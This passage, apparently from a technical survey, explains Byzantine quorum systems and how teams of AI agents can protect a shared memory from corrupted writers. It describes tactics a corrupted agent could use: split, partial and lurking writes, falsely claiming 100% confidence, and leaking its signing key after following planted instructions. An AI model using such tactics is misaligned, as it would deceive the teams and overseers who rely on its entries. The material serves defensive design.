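But a low load can make a memory more likely to fail when servers crash. If each server crashes independently with probability 1/8, there is at least a 64% chance that the improved grid has no working quorum left, because one crash in every row is enough to disable every quorum. Another design in the same paper nests the servers in groups of four, five levels deep, and forms each quorum from three out of every four at each level. It also tolerates 15 Byzantine servers and has a similar load, but its chance of having no working quorum is at most 0.01%.

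For opaque systems, the load is at least one half, however many servers there are. The voting rule requires the reader's quorum to contain at least as many honest, up-to-date servers as all other servers combined, so any two quorums must share at least half their members. The servers in any given quorum therefore take part, on average, in at least half of all operations. Hiding the failure assumptions from readers thus limits performance, and it also requires more servers when f is 2 or more.

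Load does not measure how long an agent has to wait. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (Gnan, Kapitza and Berger, 2026) compared several designs for signed data on a simulated network of 16 servers in cloud regions around the world, with f = 2. The grid was the slowest. At this size, its quorum has ten servers, as many as an ordinary quorum, but an agent cannot simply use the ten fastest replies, because they must come from servers that fill particular rows and columns.

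The fastest design used only seven of the 16 servers, chosen to be close together, and let any five of them form a quorum. Requests from Europe took 187 milliseconds on average, compared with 365 when any ten of the 16 servers could form a quorum. But the faster design tolerated only two faulty servers, while 16 servers could have tolerated five. A team that shares a few files of notes will probably care more about this delay than about load, which matters when many agents use the memory at once.

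### When servers fail in groups

A bound such as 4f + 1 treats every set of f servers as equally likely to fail. But an attacker who gets into one data centre may control every machine there, while machines elsewhere remain safe. Malkhi and Reiter therefore let the designer list fail-prone sets, which are groups of servers that might fail together. They assume that, at any time, one set on the list contains all the faulty servers. Allowing any f servers to fail is the special case in which the list contains every set of f servers.

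The thresholds become conditions on these sets. For signed data, a suitable quorum system exists exactly when no three fail-prone sets together contain all the servers (as restated in *Symmetry all the way down*, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026). For unsigned data, a masking system requires that no four fail-prone sets together contain them all.

The reason for the number four is easiest to see if each quorum consists of all the servers outside one fail-prone set:

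1. The writer's quorum leaves out a set B₁, and the reader's quorum leaves out a set B₂. The quorums share every server outside those two sets.
2. The servers in a third set, B₃, are actually faulty. The remaining shared servers return the correct value.
3. If these remaining servers all belonged to a fourth set, B₄, the reader would have to consider that they might be the faulty ones, and it could not accept their value.

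The system therefore works only if some server is always outside all four sets. When every set has f servers, the four together contain at most 4f, which gives the earlier bound of n ≥ 4f + 1.

#### Treating each group as one server

Suppose the supplier team's notes are stored on 12 servers in five data centres, with six servers in one, two in each of two others, and one in each of the last two. The company expects that an attacker might take over any one data centre. A system that tolerated any six faulty servers would need 25 servers for unsigned entries.

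Malkhi and Reiter avoid this by treating each group as a single server. The designer chooses one or more servers in each data centre to represent it, and these stay the same for all reads and writes. With m groups, a masking quorum consists of the representatives of ⌈(m + 3)/2⌉ groups, so here it needs four of the five data centres. Any two quorums share three data centres, at most one of which is faulty. A reader accepts a value only if at least two data centres return it.

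The notes would now survive a takeover of the largest data centre, which holds half the machines. But an attacker who captured the two smallest data centres, with only one server each, could forge an entry that readers would accept. The protection depends on whether the groups match how servers really fail. It also depends on the number of groups, not machines, so five more servers in the largest data centre would add no protection.

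Servers can be grouped by software as well as by location. If all 12 run the same software, a single flaw might expose them all, and no quorum system can tolerate a fail-prone set that contains every server. For this reason, Martin and colleagues recommend a different implementation on each server. They consider the cost of developing and maintaining these implementations the main reason to keep the number of servers low, since hardware is comparatively cheap.

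Companies that share a memory may also disagree about which servers are likely to fail together. Some protocols let each participant choose its own list of fail-prone sets, and these tolerate more combinations of failures than protocols with a common list. Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that this extra tolerance helps only with simple tasks. If participants can solve a harder problem, such as consensus, with separate lists, they could also solve it with a suitable common list. Separate lists therefore add no fault tolerance for companies whose agents must agree on a single version of the notes, provided the companies can settle on a common list.

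### The assumption that writers are honest

Malkhi and Reiter assume in all of these constructions that clients, the agents that read and write, behave correctly. They relax this assumption only later in their paper, with a different write protocol. The f in 3f + 1, 4f + 1 and 5f is therefore the number of corrupted storage servers. A supplier team that keeps unsigned notes on five independent servers can tolerate one corrupted server, but this does not imply that five agents can tolerate one corrupted agent among them.

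Applying the formulas to agents instead of servers would also require a limit on how many agents can be wrong at once. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that Byzantine quorum models typically do not represent errors that language models share because of related training data, prompts or retrieved documents.

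## What a storage protocol can and cannot do about a corrupted writer

A corrupted writer can write false entries. It can also break the write protocol, so that honest agents see different entries or cannot read at all. Storage protocols can prevent most of this disruption, even if every writer is corrupted. They cannot keep false entries out, but they can restrict which entries each agent may write or change.

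### How a writer can attack the store itself

The basic quorum protocol relies on the writer to send the same value to every server and to choose a sensible timestamp. Liskov and Rodrigues (2005), in *Byzantine Clients Rendered Harmless*, list four ways to abuse this trust:

- **Different values under one timestamp.** Agent 1 sends "passed" to servers A and B and "failed" to C and D, both with timestamp 8. Readers may then get different answers. Signatures do not help, because agent 1 signed both values.
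- **A partial write.** Agent 1 sends "passed" to server A alone, so only agents whose quorum includes A can see it.
- **Exhausted timestamps.** Agent 1 uses the largest timestamp that the format allows. Servers accept only higher ones, so no agent can ever correct the entry.
- **Lurking writes.** Agent 1 prepares writes and gives them to an accomplice, which may be one of the storage servers. The accomplice releases them after the company has removed agent 1.

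Lurking writes undermine the obvious response to a corrupted agent, which is to remove it and correct its entries. After Agent 2 changes the audit entry to "failed", "passed" might reappear with a higher timestamp.

### Making the servers compare what they received

Malkhi and Reiter prevent split and partial writes by having the servers compare notes before they store anything. The writer picks a quorum, a value and a timestamp higher than any it has used before, and sends all three to every server in the quorum. The servers then proceed as follows:

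1. **Echo.** A server repeats the update to the whole quorum, unless the same writer has already sent it a different value with that timestamp, or a higher timestamp.
2. **Ready.** A server that receives matching echoes from every server in the quorum sends the quorum a "ready" message. It also does so if it receives f + 1 matching ready messages, since at least one of them must come from an honest server.
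3. **Store.** Once a server has ready messages from all but f members of the quorum, it acknowledges the write. It stores the value if the timestamp is higher than the one it holds.

Honest servers cannot store two different values with the same timestamp. Each value would need echoes from a quorum, but any two quorums share an honest server, which echoes only one value per timestamp. If agent 1 sends "passed" to A and B and "failed" to C and D, no server receives four matching echoes, so no honest server stores either value.

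The ready messages prevent partial writes, so either all the honest servers in the quorum eventually store a value or none do. Suppose there are five servers, B is faulty, and agent 1 sends "passed" to the quorum A, B, C and D. B echoes the update only to A, so A is the only honest server that receives four matching echoes and the only one that sends a ready message. If B sends no ready message, no server stores the value, because storing it takes three. If B sends one to C, then C has two, which is enough for it to send its own. D then has two, from A and C, so D sends one too, and A, C and D all store the value.

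This works with any number of corrupted writers, because the servers do the checking. But it needs 4f + 1 servers, as a masking system does, and each of the two rounds can take q² messages in a quorum of q servers. Malkhi and Reiter's version also allows only one writer per entry, though later work extended it to several.

A corrupted writer can still obstruct readers by writing continually, because a read that overlaps with a write may return nothing. It can also jump to the largest timestamp, because it chooses its timestamps without consulting the servers.

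### Making the writer prove each step

Liskov and Rodrigues address all four attacks with only 3f + 1 servers and quorums of 2f + 1. Instead of sending messages to each other, the servers give the writer signed certificates, which it must present at the next step. A set of 2f + 1 certificates from different servers forms a proof. A write has three phases:

1. **Read the timestamp.** The writer asks the servers for their current timestamps, each of which comes with a proof that a quorum approved it. It takes the highest and adds one.
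2. **Prepare.** The writer sends the new timestamp, the proof for the previous one, a hash of the value (a short fingerprint) and a proof that its own last write is complete. A server that approves adds the timestamp and hash to a list of prepared writes and returns a certificate.
3. **Write.** The writer sends the value with its 2f + 1 certificates from the second phase. Each server checks the value against the hash, stores it if it is newer than its current copy, and returns another certificate.

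| Proof | What 2f + 1 servers certify | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare proof | They approved this hash for this timestamp | Two values under one timestamp. It also prevents jumps, because the next timestamp must be exactly one higher than a proven one |
| Write proof | They processed this write and hold its timestamp or a higher one | Preparing a new write before finishing the last |

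Readers repair partial writes. If the servers' replies differ, the reader takes the valid one with the highest timestamp and copies it to the servers that are behind. The prepare proof makes this safe even if only one server returned that value. A read takes at most two rounds, whatever corrupted writers do.

#### Why only one lurking write survives

Suppose agent 1 obtains prepare proofs for two writes before its removal and gives both to an accomplice. Each write can cause trouble later only if at most f honest servers have reached its timestamp. If f + 1 honest servers had reached it, every reader would already see that write or a newer one.

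Each prepare proof contains certificates from 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 servers, so the two proofs share at least f + 1 servers, including an honest one. That server approved one write first and kept it on its list. It would have approved the other only after seeing a write proof for the first write's timestamp or a higher one. But such a proof needs 2f + 1 certificates, and only f honest servers and f faulty ones could have signed them. Agent 1 can therefore leave at most one lurking write.

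The limit applies to each removed writer, so ten corrupted agents could leave ten lurking writes. A faster version of the protocol usually needs only two phases, but it allows two lurking writes per removed writer. Another variant sometimes takes an extra phase, but it ensures that readers no longer see a lurking write after honest agents make two successive writes.

These limits hold only if nobody else can use the removed agent's private key. Liskov and Rodrigues suggest secure hardware that signs messages without revealing the key. An AI agent that could read its own key might pass it on, perhaps by following a planted instruction.

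### A perfectly replicated lie

Liskov and Rodrigues acknowledge that a dishonest client "can write garbage into the shared variable". In the supplier example, the supplier failed its audit, but agent 1 could obtain valid proofs for "passed" and complete the write on all four servers without violating any of the protocol's guarantees.

Cohen and Keidar (2021), in *Tame the Wild with Byzantine Linearizability*, give a formal definition of consistency that makes this limit clear. It builds on linearizability, which requires every read and write to appear to take effect at a single moment between its start and its end. This is hard to apply to a corrupted writer, whose actions may not correspond to proper writes at all. Cohen and Keidar therefore look only at what the correct processes did and saw. A history H of operations is Byzantine linearizable if there is a linearizable history H′ such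 that

H′|correct = H|correct

where "|correct" means keeping only the operations of correct processes. In other words, it must be possible to explain everything that honest agents saw by adding some operations by corrupted ones.

An ordinary stored value always meets this condition. If agent 5 reads "passed", agent 6 reads "failed" and agent 5 then reads "passed" again, we can explain the results by inserting a write by agent 1 before each read, because the definition doesn't restrict what agent 1 writes.

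Readers may want a stronger guarantee, such as always getting the first version of each message. Cohen and Keidar show how to provide this when each agent can write only to its own part of a reliable memory. They prove that it is possible if and only if fewer than half of the n agents using the memory are corrupted (f < n/2), so a group of six can tolerate two corrupted agents. Corrupted agents can restore their parts of the memory to an earlier state, and if they make up half the group, they can leave the others unable to tell which of two histories took place. The guarantee limits what corrupted contributors can do, but it ensures only that agents agree on what a contributor wrote, not that the message is true.

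### What the store can enforce

Servers can do more if they check each write against rules before accepting it. They can apply some useful rules without understanding the entry's content.

**Signed authorship.** Servers can accept a write to an entry only if it has a valid signature from the agent that owns the entry and a higher sequence number than the last write. *Byzantine-linearizable Single-Writer Multi-Reader Register in the GPU-Inspired Shared Memory Model* (2026) proves that other processes then cannot change the entry, even by resending the owner's old writes.

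A storage protocol can limit each entry to one writer. Agent 1 then cannot overwrite agent 2's record of the failed audit and can only add a conflicting entry under its own name. Cohen and Keidar consider entries with several writers useless in practice when some writers are corrupted, because an attacker who controls the timing can stop honest processes from communicating through them.

*MemLineage* (2026) keeps an agent's memory in an append-only log based on a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which changing any entry changes the hash at the top. A third party can check that an entry is in the log without holding a full copy. Deleting an entry adds a signed record of the deletion, so an attacker cannot hide the removal of evidence.

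#### Policies that depend on the current contents

An ordinary access list states which agents may perform which operations. *Sharing Memory between Byzantine Processes using Policy-Enforced Tuple Spaces* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2009) proposes more precise rules. The shared memory is a tuple space, a collection of records with several fields that processes find by content instead of by address. Before each operation, a program called a reference monitor checks which process is asking, what the operation would do and what the memory currently contains. It refuses any operation that no rule explicitly allows. In a simple example, three named processes may write to a stored number, but only to increase it.

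Such rules can replace complicated protocols. If the policy allows only one decision record and forbids its removal, all honest processes will settle on the same decision, however many others are faulty. A faulty process may still have proposed the value they settle on. The servers behind the tuple space must also do more work, because they have to process all requests in the same order.

A stricter policy lets each process post one proposal and accepts a decision only if at least f + 1 processes have proposed it, so at least one honest process must have supported it. Choosing between two values this way requires 3f + 1 processes, and choosing among k values requires (k + 1)f + 1. With 13 processes, four of them faulty, the algorithm by Bessani and colleagues needs fewer than 100 bits of shared memory for a two-way choice. An earlier algorithm that relied on access lists needed 1,764 write-once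 bits.

For the supplier notes, a policy might allow only agent 1 to write audit entries, require each entry to name a report in the company's files, and forbid changes to existing entries. A reference monitor could check these rules automatically. It would stop agent 3 from inventing an audit result, but it would accept a false "passed" from agent 1 if the entry named the real report. An attacker who plants instructions in that report acts through agent 1's permissions, so the monitor would accept the resulting entry too.

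*LogAct* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, using a shared log in which permissions to read and add entries depend on the entry type. It rejects the classical approach of running 3f + 1 copies of an agent to tolerate f faulty ones, because of the cost and because nobody can reasonably assume how many copies might misbehave. Instead, trusted verifiers audit the untrusted agent through the log.

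### Access rules in agent memories

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that current frameworks for teams of agents share either all memory or none. The survey called access lists for such memories a natural but unexplored solution, although researchers at Accenture had already built a system with detailed permissions.

That system, by Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, records which agents and resources (such as databases) contributed to each entry. An agent a working for user u at time t can read entry m only if

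A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to entry m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may use at time t. R(m) is the set of resources behind entry m, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may use at time t. Because the system checks current permissions, withdrawing an agent's access to a database also hides old entries based on that database from the agent.

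In a test with five users and six agents, sharing memory under these rules reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61% when half of the users' questions overlapped. Average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, Rezazadeh and colleagues granted permissions and later revoked them, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time. The researchers warn that the language models could still occasionally breach a policy.

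These experiments did not include corrupted agents. Read permissions could limit how far a false audit entry, such as agent 1's "passed", spreads, but agents without access to the audit files would also miss true results.

#### When a language model applies the rules

*GateMem* (2026) tests an assistant that serves many people from one shared memory, such as the staff, patients and relatives at a clinic. The benchmark has 91 long scenarios with 2,218 test questions. Some questions come from people entitled to an answer, others come from people who are not, and others concern information that a user has asked the assistant to delete. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

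| How the assistant uses its memory | Medical: legitimate requests answered correctly | Medical: access violations | Office: legitimate requests answered correctly | Office: access violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history in the prompt | 91% | 10% | 90% | 34% |
| Search without access rules | 65% | 25% | 74% | 30% |
| Search with access rules | 37% | 11% | 76% | 20% |

Access rules made search safer in both settings, but in the medical one they also left the assistant unable or unwilling to answer many legitimate questions. Deletion was also unreliable. Across the benchmark's four settings, these three methods failed to treat deleted information as gone in 2–33% of tests, so a team that asks its assistant to forget a false entry may encounter it again.

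*GateMem* measures who can get information out of a memory, not who can put it in. But its results suggest that a team should not rely on a model's judgement to enforce write permissions if ordinary code can check them.

#### What happened in a working service

Code can also contain mistakes, as Margalit and colleagues found when they tested their own commercial service, MemClaw, which gives each agent a trust level from 0 to 3. Level 0 allows only reading, level 1 allows writing within the agent's own team, level 2 adds reading other teams' entries, and level 3 adds writing to them.

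At first, an agent at level 1 could fetch another team's entry if it knew the entry's ID. The service had identified the agent correctly but didn't use that identity when handling the request. After a fix, none of 36 such attempts succeeded. Separately, 72 of 164 searches restricted to one team still returned an entry outside the searcher's permitted scope.

The service recorded authorship reliably. It identifies an agent by its credentials and discards any identity the agent supplies. The researchers built 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before, and the service returned every chain complete and with the correct authors. But each entry's writer had stated its source, so a corrupted writer could name a false one.

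Corrections were less reliable. MemClaw rejects new entries that closely resemble existing ones, and it applies this filter before it checks for contradictions. "The supplier failed its audit" may look like a duplicate of "the supplier passed its audit", so the filter can block a correction the team needs. In a test of contradictory statements, the service rejected 206 of 400 writes, though some of these were duplicates caused by repetitive test data.

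When the service accepted both statements, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. This is useful if the later entry is a correction, but a corrupted agent could also get a true entry marked as outdated by submitting a false update.

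## Requiring several agents to confirm a claim

An agent can open a supplier's audit report and check whether the supplier passed, which a storage protocol cannot do. A team can therefore keep a claim out of shared memory until several agents have checked it and found it true. If at most f of the checkers are corrupted, 2f + 1 checkers are enough to keep false claims out and let true ones in. This result rests on assumptions about honest agents that language models only partly meet.

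### How many agents have to check

Suppose that m agents check a claim, and that the claim enters the shared memory once k of them confirm it. Up to f of the m agents are corrupted. They may confirm a false claim, and they may stay silent about a true one. The numbers therefore have to meet two conditions:

- **False claims stay out.** The corrupted agents can supply f confirmations between them, so k must be at least f + 1.
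- **True claims get in.** The honest agents must be able to supply all k confirmations by themselves, because the others may never reply. So m − f must be at least k.

Together, these give

m ≥ k + f ≥ 2f + 1

To tolerate one corrupted agent, three agents check and two must agree. To tolerate two, five check and three must agree.

In a smaller group, corrupted agents could either pass or block any claim. For example, if two agents check and one is corrupted, requiring one confirmation lets the corrupted agent pass any claim, while requiring both lets it block any claim. Objections don't count under the rule, because if one objection could stop a claim, one corrupted agent could keep true claims out of the memory.

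The author of a claim can count as one of the m agents if it has examined the evidence itself. In the supplier example, two more agents would have to read the audit report. If agent 1 wrote "passed", neither would confirm it.

The limit f applies to the agents checking a claim, not to the whole team. Suppose a company has 20 agents, four of them corrupted, and picks three checkers at random for each claim. About 9% of the time, at least two will be corrupted, which is enough to pass a false claim. With five checkers and three required confirmations, this happens about 3% of the time.

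A masking quorum system also makes readers of unsigned entries wait for f + 1 matching replies, but it needs 4f + 1 servers because some honest servers miss the latest write and return an old value. Here, every honest checker can see the evidence, so all honest votes are up to date.

### What the rule assumes about honest agents

The derivation assumes that honest agents look at the evidence themselves, never make a mistake, and can tell when two texts make the same claim.

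#### Looking at the evidence

An honest agent that reads the team's notes instead of the audit report can confirm a claim without checking it. Experiments by Xu and colleagues showed that language models are prone to this kind of deference. *Silent Dissent* (2026) cites evidence that models yield to a wrong majority more readily when they are uncertain. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that the effect also depends on who the other agents are, because models respond to the social group an experimenter assigns them to.

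*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that judged a claim about whether spiders approach people. At first, four had the right answer, so a majority vote would have been correct. All seven were unsure, with confidence between 55% and 63%. After three rounds of reading each other's reasons, the group had settled on the wrong answer, and an agent that had been right with 63% confidence was now wrong with 80% confidence.

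A team can reduce this risk by collecting each agent's verdict before showing that agent the others' verdicts. It can also require each agent to cite the passage in the report that supports its verdict, although a corrupted agent could invent one.

#### Never making a mistake

Suppose that three agents check a claim, one of them is corrupted, and two must confirm. Each of the two honest agents endorses a given false claim with a probability of 5%, independently of the other. The corrupted agent supplies one confirmation, so a single honest mistake is enough to pass the claim. The probability of at least one mistake is

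1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

A larger group does not help if it also has to tolerate more corrupted agents. With the minimum of 2f + 1 checkers, the f corrupted agents can all confirm a false claim, and a mistake by any one of the f + 1 honest agents adds the last confirmation needed. The probability that the group accepts the false claim rises to 14% for f = 2 and 19% for f = 3.

Having more checkers than the minimum does help. The table is based on two assumptions. One agent is corrupted, and it endorses every false claim and never confirms a true one. Each honest agent misjudges 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones.

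| Agents that check | Confirmations needed | False claims that pass | True claims that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With four checkers, the stricter requirement keeps out more false claims but also blocks more true ones. Using five checkers reduces both kinds of error. The rule for five checkers can tolerate two corrupted agents, or one corrupted agent and an honest mistake by another. These figures hold only if agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they run on the same model or read the same source.

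#### Recognising the same claim

Before counting confirmations, a program must establish that they concern the same claim. This is easy when it compares copies of a single text. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority count to protect messages that pass between agents through outside services, which could alter them. The sender's software transmits one finished message over 2t + 1 routes. Of these, t + 1 carry the full text and the other t carry only its hash. The receiver accepts the message if more than half of the routes yield the same hash.

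In tests with five routes, every attack failed when the attacker controlled one or two routes and succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. As Lun and colleagues note, this outcome follows from the counting rule. The tests also sent all five routes through one shared system, so they did not show whether routes fail independently in practice. The method does not protect against a corrupted sender, whose false message will arrive unchanged on every route.

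Agents that check a claim independently will rarely describe it in the same words. "The supplier failed its safety audit" and "Audit outcome: non-compliant" may state the same fact, but a program that compares hashes would not match them. A program that looks for similar meanings might wrongly count "passed" and "failed" as agreement.

A corrupted agent can also exploit vague wording. If the supplier passed an audit two years ago and failed this year's, honest agents might confirm the corrupted agent's claim that "the supplier has passed a safety audit". Agent 6 would probably take this to mean the latest audit. A fixed form with separate fields for the supplier, the audit number, the date and the result would prevent this, and ordinary code could compare the entries. But such a form would be less useful for a judgement such as "the supplier's finances look weak".

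### Passing an update from server to server

*On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment* (Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter) uses the same threshold to spread updates among storage servers. After a write to a quorum, many honest servers may still lack the new entry. In each round, servers that have the entry send it to others. A server that did not get the entry from its original source accepts it only after receiving it from t different servers.

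The protocol assumes that fewer than t servers are faulty, so t corresponds to f + 1. It also assumes that at least t honest servers received the update from the source. The confirmation rule has the same two conditions, with agents in place of servers.

No honest server accepts an invented update. The first honest server to accept one would have to receive it from t servers, of which at most t − 1 are faulty. At least one honest server would therefore have accepted the update earlier, which contradicts the assumption that this server was the first.

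Once an honest server accepts an update, it also starts sending that update, and its messages count towards the threshold at other servers. Counting these second-hand messages is safe because honest servers never accept an invented update. Honest agents make mistakes, so the same practice would be dangerous in an agent memory. If a false claim collected f + 1 endorsements, every honest agent that followed the rule would endorse it too, and the entry would seem to have the whole team's support. A memory should therefore record which agents looked at the evidence and which only relied on others' endorsements.

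#### The delay

Waiting for t copies slows the spread of an update. Let F be the number of messages that a server may send in one round, n the number of servers, and α the number of honest servers that have the update at the start. Malkhi and colleagues prove that the expected delay of any such protocol is at least proportional to

(t / F) × log(n / α)

Requiring more copies of an update before accepting it slows its spread, because each new acceptance uses up t messages, where t is the number of copies required. If each server sends F messages per round, the number of honest servers that have the update can grow by a factor of at most 1 + F/t per round. If 12 honest servers start with an update and each server sends one message per round, the update needs at least 4 rounds to reach 100 honest servers when one copy is enough, 6 rounds when servers wait for two copies, and 25 rounds when they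 wait for eleven, which corresponds to tolerating ten faulty servers.

Most of the delay comes at the beginning, when few servers have collected enough copies to help spread the update. Malkhi and colleagues shorten this phase by arranging the servers in a tree and sending about a third of all messages to the group at its root. That group soon has the update and passes it down. But the number of messages its members receive grows with the size of the whole system, so they become a bottleneck.

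In simulations with t = 16, the tree was much faster than sending messages to random servers when only 17 servers started with the update. When many more started with it, the random method was faster at any realistic system size. A team that writes each entry to a large quorum therefore has little need for the tree.

#### Why a forwarded signature does not replace confirmations

With reliable digital signatures, servers would need only one copy of an update, signed by its source, to verify where it came from. Malkhi and colleagues avoid signatures because they are secure only if faulty servers have limited computing power, and their model sets no such limit. Signatures also require someone to distribute keys, and signing every message takes more computation than checking who sent it.

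If agent 1 signs the entry "passed" in a shared memory and fifty agents forward it, the signature still proves only that agent 1 wrote the entry, not that it is true. Signatures are useful only if each checker signs its own statement that it has examined the report. A corrupted agent then can't forge confirmations from other agents, but the team still needs f + 1 confirmations.

### Why agreement can need more agents

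The bound of 3f + 1 for the Byzantine generals is higher than 2f + 1 because the generals have less information, even though agreement might seem easier to achieve than truth. Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. The lieutenants can learn the order only from the commander and from each other.

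Three agents cannot solve this problem if one of them may be corrupted and messages are unsigned. Put agent 1 in the commander's place, with agents 5 and 6 as the lieutenants:

1. Agent 1 tells agent 5 that the supplier failed. Agent 6 tells agent 5 that it heard "passed" from agent 1.
2. Either agent 6 is lying, or agent 1 told the two of them different things. Agent 5 cannot tell which.
3. Agent 5 has to go with "failed", because agent 1 may be honest.
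4. But if agent 1 did tell them different things, agent 6 is in the same position and has to go with "passed". Two honest agents now hold different versions.

The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f agents tolerate f corrupted ones, three agents could use it by each simulating f of the 3f. They could then tolerate one corrupted agent among the three, which is impossible.

The problem can be solved with a fourth agent. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what it heard and takes the majority of the three reports. If agent 1 is honest, at least two of the three reports are correct. If agent 1 is corrupted, the lieutenants are all honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same result. The method extends to more corrupted agents, but the number of messages grows quickly. The paper's recursive procedure takes 9 messages for four agents with one traitor,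 156 for seven with two, and 3,609 for ten with three.

Signatures make agreement much easier. If agent 1 signs two conflicting statements and agents 5 and 6 exchange them, both can see that agent 1 is corrupted. Lamport and colleagues show that with signed messages, loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

| | Agreement on what agent 1 said | Confirmation of whether it is true |
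|---|---|---|
| What the other agents can see | Only messages | The evidence itself |
| Agents needed without signatures | 3f + 1, including agent 1 | 2f + 1 that check |
| Effect of signatures | Agreement is possible with any number of corrupted agents | The minimum stays the same |
| Result if agent 1 lies to everyone in the same way | All honest agents accept the lie | The claim does not pass |

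Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their agreement method can only ensure that all processors use the same values. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. Agents that check a claim serve the same purpose as these radars.

A corrupted checker can also send conflicting messages, for example by confirming a claim to agent 5 and denying it to agent 6. Under the assumptions of the confirmation rule, both agents still reach the same verdict, because a true claim has f + 1 confirmations from honest checkers alone and a false one has at most f even with the corrupted agents included. The conflicting messages can lead the two agents to different verdicts only if honest checkers disagree among themselves. In that case, the team also needs an agreement protocol or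 a reliable shared record of the votes.

### How groups of language models perform

Most experiments on how groups of agents cope with corrupted members concern an answer the group has to choose, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, rather than an entry in a shared memory.

#### Agents that negotiate

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one value. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a public justification, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A consensus was valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

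In 600 runs without any corrupted agent, only 41.6% ended in a valid consensus. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

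The researchers then added between one and four corrupted agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each setting. Valid consensus became rarer, and in some settings every run timed out, but the honest agents seldom settled on an invalid result. The corrupted agents mostly prevented a decision, although they could not send different messages to different agents.

Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family and a single type of attacker, so stronger models may do better. The game also had no correct answer, since any starting number was acceptable. Still, the results suggest that agents should not negotiate about whether a claim has enough support. Ordinary code can count the confirmations instead and always reach a decision.

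#### Agents that score each other's answers

In some earlier designs, one agent leads by proposing an answer for the others to vote on. A series of corrupted leaders can delay the group for a long time. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, proposes DecentLLMs, a system without a leader. Worker agents answer a question separately. Evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, each worth up to 20 points.

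The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer using the geometric median. Each evaluator's five scores form a point in five-dimensional space, and the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. A few extreme scores move it much less than they would move an average. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 64% for voting that requires a two-thirds majority and 50% for voting that requires a simple majority. Jo assumed that the leader proposes a middling answer and the others accept it, rather than running complete voting systems, and this assumption is unfavourable to voting.

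Jo tested resistance to attack on one question, starting with eight honest evaluators, each running on a different model, and adding corrupted evaluators one at a time. The corrupted evaluators gave full marks to a corrupted worker's answer and zero to all others. The system still chose a correct answer with six corrupted evaluators, but with seven it chose the corrupted worker's answer.

Seven out of fifteen is still a minority (15 = 2 × 7 + 1), so a count of reliable yes-or-no confirmations would have withstood this attack. Scores are more fragile because honest evaluators score differently, and Jo warns that a wide spread among honest scores gives corrupted evaluators more influence. The attack was also easy to spot, since the corrupted worker had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random.

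The honest evaluators also made serious mistakes. Two of the eight gave a wrong answer 100 out of 100, and it finished fourth, ahead of two correct answers. Both might have confirmed that answer if a team had asked them to, and one corrupted agent would then have brought the total to three confirmations.

### Correct answers with six of seven agents "malicious"

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven agents gave correct answers even when six of them were malicious. They say this exceeds the classical limit, which requires that fewer than a third of the agents be faulty. If that were right, the thresholds for both agreement and confirmation would be far stricter than language models need.

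The experiments used school-level mathematics problems and questions that test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the first tests, agents discussed each question with the agents they were connected to. When every agent could talk to every other, the group's majority answer was right for 90% of the mathematics problems and 80% of the safety questions.

Zheng and colleagues then added CP-WBFT, which gives each answer a confidence level. An agent adopts another agent's answer if that answer has a higher confidence level than its own. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of agents supporting it only to break ties. In one version, agents state their own confidence, and in the other, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity. With the classifier, the group's answer was right every time, although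 only one agent in seven had been right at the start.

#### What "malicious" meant

The malicious agents in this study were weaker models with the same instructions as the honest agent, and they did not try to deceive anyone. In the first tests, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini and the others on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones tend to get wrong.

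Even so, the weak models were often right. In the mathematics test where all agents could talk to each other, 63% of the initial answers were correct. If the six "malicious" agents had always been wrong, at most 14% would have been correct. More than half of their answers must have been correct.

In the classifier's test, all six weak agents started with wrong answers. But the classifier had learned from examples to recognise when these particular models are right, and it needs access to the inner workings of every agent, which a real attacker would be unlikely to provide.

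#### One agent that lies about its confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the version in which agents state their own confidence by adding a lying agent that gave answers from a weak model and claimed 100% confidence. Because the method looks for the highest confidence, one such agent can outweigh all the others.
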